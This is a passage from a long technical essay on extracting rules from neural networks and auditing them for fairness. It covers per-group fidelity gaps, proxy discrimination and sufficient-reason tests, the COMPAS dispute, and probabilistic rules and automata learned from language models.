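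Neural networks had much larger gaps than logistic regressions in these simulations. That is unsurprising, because LIME fits weighted sums and a logistic regression is based on one. The pattern was less regular for the trees that Balagopalan and colleagues fitted. Their fidelity gap was larger for the neural network on three datasets, but on Adult it was 3.4 points for the network and 4.5 for the logistic regression. The gap probably depends on how well the form of the explanation suits the model, and not only on how complex the model is.

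Mhasawade and colleagues also used the Adult data, and some results were the opposite of those in the simulation. Giving the network each person's sex raised the fidelity gap from 6.7 to 7.8 points, but the corresponding change had lowered it in the simulation. Leaving out nationality lowered the gap, but leaving out a relevant feature had raised it in the simulation. The simulations identify possible causes of the gap but don't predict how it will change on a particular dataset.

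Most later tests also concern explanations other than rules, but one finding probably applies to rules too. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026) examined explanations written by language models and traced differences in faithfulness between groups to certain feature values. These values triggered errors regardless of group, but they were more common in some groups than in others.

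Extracted rules can match a network less closely for one demographic group than for another, even when neither the network nor the rules use group membership. Suppose that a network approves applicants with a steady income unless they recently went bankrupt, and that the rules omit this exception. If 5 percent of one group and 1 percent of another have both a steady income and a recent bankruptcy, the rules wrongly predict approval for these people, and fidelity is 4 percentage points lower for the first group.

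Explanations can also be equally faithful for two groups but harder to follow when they describe members of one of them. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) treats this difference separately. In an ordered rule list, it would arise if most members of one group met the conditions of an early line while most members of another matched nothing until line 40. Per-group fidelity would not reveal the difference, but the average number of conditions that apply to each group's members would.

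### Different group gaps at nearly equal fidelity

In the invented lending example, four rule sets have the same fidelity, but their group gaps range from −40 to 48.9 points. Real data allow wide ranges too, though most of the evidence concerns accuracy. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that predict almost equally well.

*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) plots the group gaps by race and sex for many rule sets that predict whether defendants reoffend. The gaps varied widely, and those by race could differ greatly even between two rule sets with similar accuracy. But the rule sets were only 56 to 65 percent accurate, and always predicting "won't reoffend" would be about 55 percent accurate on these data. A rule set that gives nearly everyone the same answer has almost no group gap, so part of the spread may come from rule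 sets that barely distinguish between defendants.

In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) calculated the smallest and largest possible gaps between groups instead of sampling models. They studied decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches can merge again and which include rule lists as a special case. The diagrams predicted which credit card customers in Taiwan would fail to pay. The calculation covered only diagrams whose error exceeded the best diagram's error by at most 1 percent of the difference between that error and the error from always predicting the more common outcome.

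With up to seven tests, these diagrams could predict default 27.9 percentage points more often for women or 19.3 points more often for men. With at most four tests, the range was almost as wide, from 27.2 points more often for women to 18.1 points more often for men. Langlade and colleagues averaged these figures over five training samples of 500 customers each and measured the gaps on those same customers, so the extremes would probably be smaller for new customers. Each test can also combine several features in a weighted sum, which makes these diagrams more flexible than readable rules.

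Limiting length had a stronger effect on scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for different features and compare the total with a cut-off. With at most nine features and a somewhat looser limit on error, the possible gaps ranged from 12.4 to 0.9 percentage points, with more predicted defaults among women at both ends. Langlade and colleagues call a disadvantage for women inevitable under these limits. That claim is too strong, because the end of the range most favourable to women varied by about 11 percentage points between samples. Still, the result suggests that a limit on length can itself affect the gap between groups, so a gap measured on a short surrogate may partly reflect that limit.

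Both studies compare predictions with actual outcomes, not with a network's output. The range should be narrower for rule sets with high fidelity, since two rule sets that each disagree with a network on 5 percent of inputs can disagree with each other on at most 10 percent. On tasks that are hard to predict, equally accurate models can disagree more often than this because they can make their mistakes on different inputs.

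Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fairwashing* that a rule list agreed with a model on 90.8 percent of cases in census income data but showed a gap of only 0.058 between demographic groups, compared with 0.13 for the model.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to report fidelity for each group, which gives auditors a usable bound. If the rules show a gap of 3 points between groups and their fidelity is 98 percent in each group, the network's gap is between −1 and 7 points. If only the overall fidelity of 98 percent is known and the minority is 10 percent of the population, the network's gap could be anywhere from −17 to 23 points.

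Measuring fidelity for each group requires knowing which group each test case belongs to, and many organisations don't record race. It also requires more data, because estimating fidelity to within 5 points takes about 600 test cases from each group. If the auditor can't sample each group separately, a random sample needs about 6,000 people to include 600 from a minority that makes up 10 percent of applicants. The sample would have to be larger still for combinations such as Black women, which Balagopalan and colleagues left out because they had too few cases.

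Another remedy is to fit the rules with more attention to the group they describe least accurately. Balagopalan and colleagues tried a common version of this for decision trees, repeating examples from smaller groups until every group was equally large in the tree's training data. Overall fidelity hardly fell, but the fidelity gaps didn't shrink consistently, and for the logistic regression on the intensive care data, the gap grew substantially. One likely reason is that this method helps the smallest group, which the rules may already describe more accurately, as they did for women in the Adult data.

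Just Train Twice doesn't require group labels. It fits an explanation, finds the examples that the explanation gets wrong, and fits again with more weight on those. Applied to LIME, it reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. Balagopalan and colleagues did not try it on trees. Because the length of a rule set is limited, using the extra weight to describe one group better could mean describing another worse or adding rules.

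Making fidelity equal across groups is a poor goal by itself, because one can achieve it by describing the better-served group less well. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest choosing the explanation with the highest fidelity for its worst-served group. Describing the other groups less well never helps under this criterion, but a gap in fidelity between groups may remain.

Another way to narrow the fidelity gap is to change the network. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the law student network to reduce its own group gap, and the tree's fidelity gap fell to 0.8 points. The comparable figure for the original network is 3.9 points rather than 7.4, because the 7.4 came from training on data with equal numbers of passes and failures, and the new network was trained without this balancing. Retraining also lowered the network's AUC for predicting who passes from 83 percent to 62 percent. This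 method may suit a developer who wants a fairer network anyway, but it does not help an auditor, who has to describe the network that is making the decisions.

An auditor who can run the network and knows people's groups can do better by measuring the network's group gap directly, which takes one run per test case and no rules. Comparing that gap with the rules' gap on the same people shows whether the rules misstate it. In the invented example, this comparison exposes three of the four faulty rule sets. It misses the one that approves 40 majority applicants whom the network refuses and refuses 40 whom the network approves. Only measuring fidelity within the majority shows that those 80 people would get the wrong explanation.

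## Demographic correlations that no rule mentions

Suppose a lending model refuses every applicant from certain postcodes and approves everyone else. In one city, 60 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B live in those postcodes, so their refusal rates differ by 50 percentage points. In a second city, 35 percent of each group lives there, so the refusal rates are equal. The rule "if the applicant lives in a listed postcode, refuse" matches every decision the model makes in both cities, for both groups.

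If a rule set is exact, the gap in refusals is

P(a refusal applies | group A) − P(a refusal applies | group B).

The gap in refusal rates between two groups depends on both the conditions for refusal in the rules and how often members of each group meet those conditions. A list of rules therefore can't determine the gap without data on the population. Better extraction can recover a weak association or a rare exception, but it can't replace that data.

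In the first city, living in a listed postcode is a proxy for belonging to group A. A proxy is a feature that is not a protected attribute but is correlated with one. Whether a feature is a proxy also depends on the population, since the same postcodes are not a proxy in the second city.

### Proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define a test for whether a model relies on a proxy. They look for a part of the model's program whose result is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the model's output. Two numbers measure this:

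- The association is 0 if the result and the attribute are independent, and 1 if each completely determines the other. (Its technical name is normalised mutual information.)
- The influence is the probability that the output changes when one person's result is replaced by that of another person chosen at random.

In the first city, if the groups are equally large, 35 percent of all applicants live in the listed postcodes. The probability that exactly one of two random applicants lives there is 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455. This difference always changes the decision, so the influence is also 0.455. The association is 0.12. In the second city, the influence is the same but the association is zero, so there is no proxy use.

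An association of 0.12 looks low for a gap of 50 points. The measure is high only when the postcode predicts the group and the group predicts the postcode. Datta and colleagues chose a two-way measure because a model's inputs taken together can nearly always reveal someone's race, so a one-way test would flag most models. They give the example of a bank that lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black postcode. The full postcode reveals an applicant's likely race, but the part that the bank uses does not.

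The test can also detect discrimination that leaves no overall gap in refusal rates between groups. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that hides its bias by offering loans to people who don't much want them. In the postcode example, the model could refuse keen applicants from the listed postcodes and lukewarm applicants from everywhere else. If half of each group is keen, regardless of postcode, the model refuses 50 percent of both groups, but it refuses 60 percent of the keen applicants in group A and only 10 percent of those in group B. This is still proxy use because the postcode condition has the same association and influence as before.

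Applying the test requires the model's program, not only its answers. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based on inputs and outputs alone can meet four plausible requirements. For example, suppose a model receives an applicant's race and a postcode indicator that always matches it, and refuses the applicant if exactly one of the two is "on". Changing race alone would change the answer, so the model uses race. If the postcode indicator replaces race, the new model compares the indicator with itself and never refuses anyone. One requirement is that swapping an input for a perfect predictor of it should make no difference, which implies that the new model still uses race. The other requirements imply that it doesn't, because its answer never changes.

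Datta and colleagues' method for finding proxy use works on decision trees, rule lists and linear models, but they say that deep networks would produce programs too large to search. An auditor could apply the method to rules extracted from a network. However, the rules and the network are different programs, so one can contain proxy use that the other lacks even if they agree on every input. The method also misses a strong proxy made up of many weak ones scattered through the program.

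Removing the protected attribute often leaves an obvious proxy. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult income data without gender, and its first test was on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". They also used records of 125 Japanese credit applications, which come with rules written by an expert. One rule refuses credit to unemployed, unmarried women, and the file includes a comment that this is discriminatory. A tree trained on these records without gender first tested for joblessness. That test had an association of 0.020 with gender, compared with 0.005 for the whole tree. Datta and colleagues think a lender could defend the test as a business necessity, but their method requires a person to make such judgments.

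### Sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, propose a test that uses no population data. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and prove that this is so exactly when every sufficient reason includes a protected feature:

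1. If some sufficient reason includes no protected feature, it still applies after any change to the protected features, so the decision stays the same.
2. If no change to the protected features can alter the decision, the other facts are enough to guarantee it. Some minimal set of those facts is then a sufficient reason without a protected feature.

Consider a college that admits applicants who have good grades and also meet at least one of three conditions, which are passing an entrance exam, being male, and coming from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features. Bob has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. His two sufficient reasons for admission are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich hometown". Both include a protected feature, so his admission is biased, even though changing either feature alone would not reverse it. Lisa has good grades,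 passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission is unbiased because "good grades and passed the exam" is enough. But "good grades and rich hometown" is also a sufficient reason for admitting her, which proves that the college would treat some other applicants differently because of their hometown.

In the postcode example, the only sufficient reason for a refusal is "lives in a listed postcode". If group membership is the only protected feature, no decision is biased in either city. Darwiche and Hirth mention postcodes as a feature one might protect, but protecting them makes every decision biased in both cities, including the one without a gap. The table compares the two tests, with cut-offs for proxy use low enough to include the first city.

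| Model | Gap in refusals | Proxy use of group membership | Biased if only the group is protected | Biased if postcode is protected too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses listed postcodes, first city | 50 points | yes | no | yes |
| Refuses listed postcodes, second city | 0 | no | no | yes |
| Refuses keen applicants from listed postcodes and lukewarm ones from elsewhere, first city | 0 | yes | no | yes |
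| Refuses everyone in group A | 100 points | yes | yes | yes |

Sufficient reasons also show how an exact rule set can mislead. Suppose two rules describe a network completely: "if male and steady income, approve" and "if female and clean record, approve". A man with both a steady income and a clean record meets the first rule, which suggests that his sex mattered, but a woman with both would also be approved. "Steady income and clean record" is therefore a sufficient reason for approval, but neither rule states it because the two rules together already cover everyone it applies to.

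*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) explains that one decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, which makes listing them impractical. Darwiche and Hirth avoid the list by working out all the reasons together. Their method is fast once someone has translated the model into a suitable logical circuit, but for a large network that translation is as hard as exact rule extraction.

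### The COMPAS dispute

A surrogate can also make the opposite error and use race when the model does not, just as the rule about home ownership closely matched a network that used only savings. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could match the model fairly well by predicting that Black people will be arrested.

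Such a surrogate can even be right about everyone. Suppose that a model gives a risk score of 10 to people aged 20 and a score of 4 to anyone aged 30 or over. Everyone in group A is 20 or 40, and everyone in group B is 30. The formula

score = 16 − 0.3 × age − 3 (for group B only)

gives every person the correct score, although the model uses only age. The formula assumes that the score falls steadily with age, which is false, and the term for group B corrects the resulting error. For a 30-year-old in group A it would predict 7 instead of 4, but there are no such people in this population.

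Rudin argues that something similar happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in bail and parole decisions in the United States. Using data on thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, ProPublica fitted a formula that predicted their COMPAS scores from race, age, criminal history and other features. Race had a statistically significant effect, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history.

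Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the score:

1. According to its documentation, COMPAS adds up contributions from age, age at first arrest and several questionnaire scales. Only the two age variables can lower the score.
2. At any age, the lowest score should therefore belong to people with no earlier arrests and the least risky answers. Comparing these lowest scores across ages shows the effect of age.
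3. The lowest scores do not form a straight line. They fall by 0.056 a year until about age 33, by 0.032 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. ProPublica's formula assumed a straight line.
4. After subtracting this age effect from everyone's score, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the remainder from age and criminal history, with and without race.

With the most accurate of four methods, including race reduced the typical error in predicting the COMPAS general score only from 0.520 to 0.506. Rudin and colleagues infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, once one accounts for age and criminal history. They also repeated ProPublica's regression and, like ProPublica, found a large effect of race, so the two groups disagree about how to interpret that effect.

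Their criticism of ProPublica's inference is sound, but their evidence that race makes little difference is weaker. Including race reduced the error in all eight of their comparisons, by 1.5 to 3 percent, and a small reduction in error can correspond to a sizeable difference between groups. With two groups of equal size, one would expect the error to drop from 0.520 to 0.506 if membership of one group raised the score by at least 0.24 points. For someone under 33, a 0.24-point increase is equivalent to being about four years younger.

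The difference need not come from race itself. The general score also draws on 12 questions about work and education and 10 about substance abuse, and Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers. One question asks how hard it is to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. They acknowledge that COMPAS may rely heavily on such questions, which could be proxies for race.

ProPublica's other main finding, which did not depend on a surrogate, was that among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as high-risk. Rudin and colleagues show that the rule "if aged 24 or younger, predict arrest within two years" produces the same kind of disparity, with a gap of about 10 percentage points. As with the postcodes, the rule doesn't mention race. The gap arises because Black defendants in the data were younger, with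 a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants.

COMPAS had a larger gap than this rule, but Rudin and colleagues report that a simple model using age and the number of previous offences has an equally large one. Rudin recommends replacing COMPAS with a simple, readable model. Her example, which is about as accurate, predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. People can read this list without a surrogate, but its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, and reading it does not reveal the racial gap in those rates.

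Rudin and colleagues also argue that ProPublica undermined its own finding about error rates. They say that by adjusting for age and criminal history in its regression, ProPublica accepted that a score based only on those features would be fair. This is unconvincing, because someone can adjust for age to find the source of a gap and still object to the gap. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) attributes the whole scandal to a flawed surrogate, an explanation that ignores the error rates.

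Others joined the dispute:

- Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, denied the allegations. As Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, summarises its position, the algorithm predicts reoffending accurately regardless of race.
- *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply to ProPublica, concluded that faulty statistics and data analysis lay behind its report. ProPublica defended its work in a technical response in 2016, which CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* includes in its reading list.
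- Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the data that ProPublica had compiled on reoffending within two years. This matters more for the error rates than for the formula, which predicted scores and not arrests.
- Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as based on 137 variables. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, had rejected that figure when another paper used it. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score.

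The COMPAS formula is secret, so outsiders can't settle whether it uses a proxy for race. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Either term would suit ProPublica's formula, which described a real association between race and COMPAS scores but could not show what caused it.

### Searching for discrimination with extracted rules

In *Unmasking the Shadows*, Sabbatini and Calegari (2024) planted discrimination in loan data and tested whether extracted rules would reveal it. The data held 480 applications, 394 from men and 86 from women. Lenders had approved 54 of the women's applications, and the researchers changed 15, 30 or 45 of these approvals to refusals. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on each version of the data. They then extracted rules with three methods that only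 query the model.

The percentages of men and women approved in the table come from the published counts.

| Women's approvals reversed | Men the model approves | Women the model approves | Gap | Fidelity of the rules | Do the rules mention gender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 83.7% | 0.8 points | 99% | no |
| 28% | 85.3% | 67.4% | 17.8 points | 99% | no |
| 56% | 85.3% | 5.8% | 79.5 points | 97% | yes |
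| 83% | 85.0% | 1.2% | 83.9 points | 100% | yes |

In the second row, all three methods produced the same rules as for the original data: approve applicants with a good credit history and refuse the rest. Sabbatini and Calegari consider this correct because they classify the model as fair. But women's approval rate was 79 percent of men's, just below the 80 percent they give as the usual threshold for fairness, and the rules do not reflect this gap of almost 18 percentage points.

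The fidelity of 99 percent is also misleading. Figures that Sabbatini later published for the same data imply that 338 men and 72 women have a good credit history. The rules approve all of them, but the model approves only 336 men and 58 women in total. The rules must therefore disagree with the model on at least 2 men and 14 women, so their fidelity is at most 84 percent for women and 96.7 percent overall. The published figure probably comes from the 72 applicants held back for testing, where one disagreement would give 98.6 percent.

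In the third and fourth rows, the rules do reveal the discrimination. One method's rules for the third row refuse applicants with a bad credit history, then refuse women, then approve everyone else. For the fourth row, its rules test gender first and credit history second. The two lists give identical answers for every applicant, so the new order doesn't support Sabbatini and Calegari's inference that gender had become the model's main criterion.

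This was an easy test because the model received gender as an input. Sabbatini and Calegari left proxies to later work, and they say that people, rather than rule extraction, should identify which features are correlated with a protected attribute.

*A Fairness-Oriented Visual Extension for the PSyKE Platform* (Sabbatini, January 2026) describes a tool that supplies some of the missing population data. It extends PSyKE, a software package for rule extraction, with a heatmap table showing the share of each group that each rule covers. In the postcode example, the table would show 60 and 10 percent for the two groups in the first city and 35 percent for both groups in the second.

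Sabbatini tried it on the Adult data, using a model that classifies people by comparing them with the 150 most similar people in the training data. The extracted rules had a fidelity of 91 percent:

| Rule | Men covered | Women covered |
|---|---|---|
| If no bachelor's degree, predict a low income | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Else if male, predict a high income | 25.3% | 0% |
| Else predict a low income | 0% | 22.5% |

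The model predicts a high income for women at 6.6 percent of the rate for men, and the rules never predict one for a woman, so they exaggerate an already extreme disparity.

Uneven rules can cancel out, so Sabbatini goes too far in saying that an uneven heatmap always means the rules are biased. If one approval rule covers 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women, and another covers 10 percent of men and 30 percent of women, both groups have the same approval rate.

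The heatmap also reproduces the rules' errors. For the loan model with 28 percent of women's approvals reversed, it would show approval rates of 85.8 percent for men and 83.7 percent for women. That is a gap of about 2 points, while the model's actual gap is 18 points.

### What rules add to a measured gap

Counting the model's approvals for men and women reveals the 18-point gap at once. It also works when gender is not an input, in which case exact rules in terms of the model's inputs can't mention it. (Researchers could extract gender rules from BERT because the model was choosing between "he" and "she".)

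Rule extraction is more useful for finding out where a known gap comes from. In the Adult example, the rules predict a low income for 100 percent of women and 74.7 percent of men, a gap of 25.3 points. The education rule accounts for 2.8 points of this gap, and the rules that separate men from women account for the other 22.5. An auditor might accept the part due to education and object to the rest. But the split depends on the order of the rules. If the list tested sex first, that test would account for every low-income prediction for women, and the education rule would account for none of them.

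Rules can also help an auditor choose which groups to compare. In the example with keen and lukewarm applicants, the overall gap is zero, so an auditor who measured only that would find nothing wrong. A rule such as "if listed postcode and keen, refuse" gives the auditor a reason to measure keen applicants separately, which reveals the gap of 50 points.

Finally, an exact rule can be used to predict the gap in a new population without any applications from it. If the lender plans to expand to a city where 45 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B live in the listed postcodes, and applicants there resemble residents, the gap in refusals will be 25 points. A direct measurement in the first city can't provide this figure. But the prediction may fail if the rule is only a surrogate that worked in the first city, like the formula that was correct for everyone until it was applied to a 30-year-old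 from group A.

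## Rules that carry probabilities

Attaching numbers to rules is the main reply to the complaint that rules lose statistical associations. For the lending network, "if owns home, approve with probability 57.5 percent" is true on average, while the strict rule "if owns home, approve" is false. The probability preserves the tendency that a yes-or-no rule loses. How much of the lost associations this method recovers depends on what the numbers measure and how they combine when several rules apply.

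### Support, confidence and lift

Analysts commonly describe a rule of this kind with three numbers:

- Support is the share of all inputs that meet the rule's conditions and get its output.
- Confidence is the share of the inputs meeting the conditions that get the output. For yes-or-no answers, it is the same as precision.
- Lift is the confidence divided by the overall frequency of the output. A lift of 1 means that there is no association.

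Suppose 800 people apply for loans, 100 of each of the eight kinds, and the lender approves each one at random with the probability that the lending network gives. On average, the lender approves 410 of them, or 51.25 percent.

| Condition for "approve" | Applicants who meet it | Approved | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and clean record | 200 | 180 | 22.5% | 90% | 1.76 |
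| Steady income | 400 | 280 | 35% | 70% | 1.37 |
| Owns home | 400 | 230 | 28.75% | 57.5% | 1.12 |
| Does not own home | 400 | 180 | 22.5% | 45% | 0.88 |

The last two confidences differ by 12.5 percentage points, which is the association between home ownership and approval. Confidence alone can mislead. If a network approved 95 percent of all applicants regardless of their car, "if red car, approve" would have a confidence of 95 percent but a lift of 1.

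Each of these numbers applies to a single rule. An applicant with a steady income and a home meets the conditions of two rules in the table, which have confidences of 70 and 57.5 percent, but such applicants have an average probability of 77.5 percent. Single-feature rules can also miss an association completely. In the artificial task that the plain decision tree failed, the answer depends on whether exactly one of two features is high, and every single-feature rule has a lift of 1.

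Many weak features can also combine into strong evidence. Suppose approvals and refusals are equally common, and each of 20 features is 1.2 times as common among approved applicants as among refused ones. A rule that predicts approval from any one of these features has a confidence of 54.5 percent, so a program that kept only rules above 60 percent would drop all 20. Yet if the features are otherwise unrelated, an applicant with all of them has a 97 percent chance of approval.

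### Total variation distance

To check whether numbered rules match a network, one has to compare probabilities and not just answers. The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is

½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of outputs.

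For nurses, the first of the two imagined pronoun models gave "she" a probability of 51 percent, and the second gave it 99 percent. Both models' top answer is "she", but the distance between them is ½ × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.48. The rule "if nurse, 'she'", read as a probability of 100 percent, is 0.49 from the first model and 0.01 from the second. Adding "with probability 51 percent" to the rule reduces its distance from the first model to zero.

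Some researchers use the largest probability gap for any single output instead of the total variation distance. The two measures are equal when there are two possible outputs, but they can differ greatly when there are many. If one model spreads its probability evenly over 100 words and another does the same over 100 different words, the total variation distance is 1 but the largest single gap is only 0.01.

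*Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) shows that some formal equivalences that hold for transformers with yes-or-no outputs fail when the outputs are probabilities.

### Rules with confidence values

"Confidence" has a different meaning in work on extracting rules from weights. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, starts from penalty logic, in which every statement has a number. A situation's penalty is the sum of the numbers of all the statements it violates, and the logic accepts the situation with the lowest penalty. One example has four statements:

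- 100: if A, then neither B nor C;
- 3: A;
- 2: B;
- 2: C.

Accepting A means rejecting B and C, which carries a penalty of 4, while accepting B and C means rejecting A, which carries a penalty of 3. B and C together therefore outweigh A, though each alone is weaker. Odense compares them to red flags that are unconvincing alone but decisive in combination. Ordinary if-then rules cannot add up weak evidence this way.

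For networks whose connections have the same weight in both directions, an exact translation into penalty logic exists, but it can be as complicated as the network. Odense describes a quicker method, which Tran and d'Avila Garcez published in 2016. For a unit with three on-or-off inputs and weights of 2, −1 and −0.5, it works like this:

1. Start with a rule that includes every input, and put "not" before those with negative weights: "first and not second and not third".
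2. Set the rule's confidence to the average size of the weights, 3.5/3 or about 1.17.
3. Drop any input whose weight is at most half the confidence in size. The cut-off is 0.58, so the third input goes.
4. Recalculate the confidence from the remaining weights, which gives 1.5. Both weights exceed half of that, so stop.

The result is "the unit is on if and only if the first input is on and the second is off", with a confidence of 1.5. This confidence replaces the weights of 2 and 1, and the rule omits the third input. If the unit has no bias, it is more likely to be on than off whenever the first input is on, so the rule is wrong for the two of the eight input combinations in which the first and second inputs are both on.

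Odense also proves that this kind of confidence is not a reliable measure of how often a rule is right. For a unit with ten inputs that all have the same very large positive weight, the method extracts the rule "on if and only if all ten inputs are on" with very high confidence. But a single active input switches the unit on, so the rule is right for only about 0.15 percent of random inputs.

Odense addresses this by turning each rule into an M-of-N rule, using the confidence to choose M. On 12 small networks, this reduced the average error from 17–36 percent to 10–16 percent. Some error was unavoidable because the rules gave definite answers, while the networks' units were random.

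Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, applied M-of-N rules to deeper networks but left out the confidence values. For each unit, they sorted the inputs by the size of their weights, tried every M and N in that order, and chose the rule that minimized error + β × complexity, where β sets the penalty for longer rules.

The method worked well only on the final layer. With a mild penalty on complexity, its rules were 98.7 percent accurate for handwritten digits and 99.9 percent for a set of faces. Each rule concerns one label, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. With ten digits, a rule that never predicted its digit would be right about 90 percent of the time.

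In the layer before that, accuracy was worse regardless of rule length. Odense and d'Avila Garcez blame the combined effect of many weak inputs, as Towell and Shavlik did. Confidence values like those Odense describes would not have solved the problem, because that method also drops small weights.

### Soft decision trees

In a soft decision tree, every branching point sends an input right with some probability and left otherwise. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) calculates that probability from a weighted sum of all the input features, so many weak features can contribute to one decision. Each leaf holds a fixed probability distribution over the possible answers.

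There are two ways to get a prediction from such a tree. One is to average the distributions of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each. The other is to use only the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Take an invented tree with one branching point, whose right leaf gives "approve" 90 percent and whose left leaf gives it 20 percent:

| Probability of going right | Prediction from the average | Prediction from the likeliest leaf |
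|---|---|---|
| 51% | 55.7% | 90% |
| 49% | 54.3% | 20% |

Using the most likely leaf brings back a threshold, at the branching point instead of the output. Frosst and Hinton chose this method although averaging was marginally more accurate. Explaining an average would require examining every branching point in the tree. In a tree with eight levels of branching, that means 255 points, compared with eight on a single path.

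They trained the tree by distillation, teaching it to reproduce the network's probabilities. The targets combined those probabilities with the true labels, so the tree could learn, for example, that the network gave a badly written 3 some probability of being an 8. On handwritten digits, a tree trained on the labels alone was 94.45 percent accurate, the distilled tree 96.76 percent and the network 99.21 percent. On a dataset of letters, distillation raised accuracy only from 78 to 81 percent, although the teacher networks together reached 95.9 percent.

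These figures are accuracies, not fidelities, so they don't show how closely the tree's probabilities matched the network's. The tree must lose some of the differences between the network's outputs, because with eight levels and the likeliest-leaf method it can produce at most 256 distributions, and all images that reach the same leaf get the same one.

### Probabilistic automata

Rules for text need to keep track of what came before. A probabilistic automaton does this with a set of states, each with a probability distribution over the next token. After each token, the current state and that token determine the next state. Each state is therefore like a rule of the form "after text of this kind, the next token has these probabilities".

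Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, learn such automata by querying a language model, much as Blum and colleagues later learned Horn rules:

1. Make a table with a row for each of several beginnings of texts and a column for each of several continuations. Fill it with the model's probabilities for the last token of each continuation.
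2. Treat two rows as equal if no probability in them differs by more than a tolerance, such as 0.1. Add rows until every row extended by one token equals some existing row, and add columns to separate rows that look equal but lead to different predictions.
3. Group equal rows into states, and give each state a weighted average of its rows' probabilities.
4. Sample texts from the model and the automaton, and look for a place where their predictions differ by more than the tolerance. If there is one, add the beginnings of that text to the table and repeat.

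Step 3 is awkward because equality within a tolerance isn't transitive. With a tolerance of 0.1, a probability of 0.50 counts as equal to 0.58, and 0.58 counts as equal to 0.66, but 0.50 does not count as equal to 0.66. The algorithm therefore splits groups until every pair of rows within a group is equal.

Unlike a yes-or-no threshold, which treats 51 and 99 percent alike, a tolerance of 0.1 preserves strong preferences and merges weak ones.

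Weak statistical associations can matter a lot when there are many possible tokens. For one artificial language with 20 symbols, a tolerance of 0.1 produced an automaton with a single state, whose top prediction differed from the model's 37.6 percent of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05 and two other cut-offs removed, the automaton had 152 states and its top prediction differed 9.3 percent of the time.

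Weiss and colleagues compared their automata with n-grams, which predict each token from the n − 1 tokens before it by counting what followed those tokens in a sample of text. The automata were perfect on three languages designed to require a longer memory, while the n-grams' top predictions were wrong 12 to 19 percent of the time. The n-grams did much better than the automata on harder tasks, including natural language. On one of these tasks, an automaton with 5,000 states disagreed with the model on 59.3 percent of top predictions, compared with 28.5 percent for n-grams.

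In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) applied a related method to GPT-2. They restricted its completions of "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" to ten fields, kept the two most likely and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100 percent. They did this with two settings of the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The first setting makes "medicine" one token, and the second makes it three.

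| Start of sentence | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

A rule that gave only the top answer would show no difference between men and women. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.43 with the first setting and 0.28 with the second. But keeping only two fields may exaggerate these distances. If engineering and business were almost tied for second place after both sentences, a tiny difference would decide which got a probability and which got zero. Changing the setting also changed the top answer from medicine to art, so the automaton describes GPT-2 with a particular tokenizer setting and cut-off.

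The method works well on narrow tasks. When Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 write decimal numbers digit by digit, statistical tests found no difference between 10,000 of its numbers and 10,000 from the automaton. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) extends the approach to models that provide only the probability of a whole text, and produces automata with low error and relatively few states.

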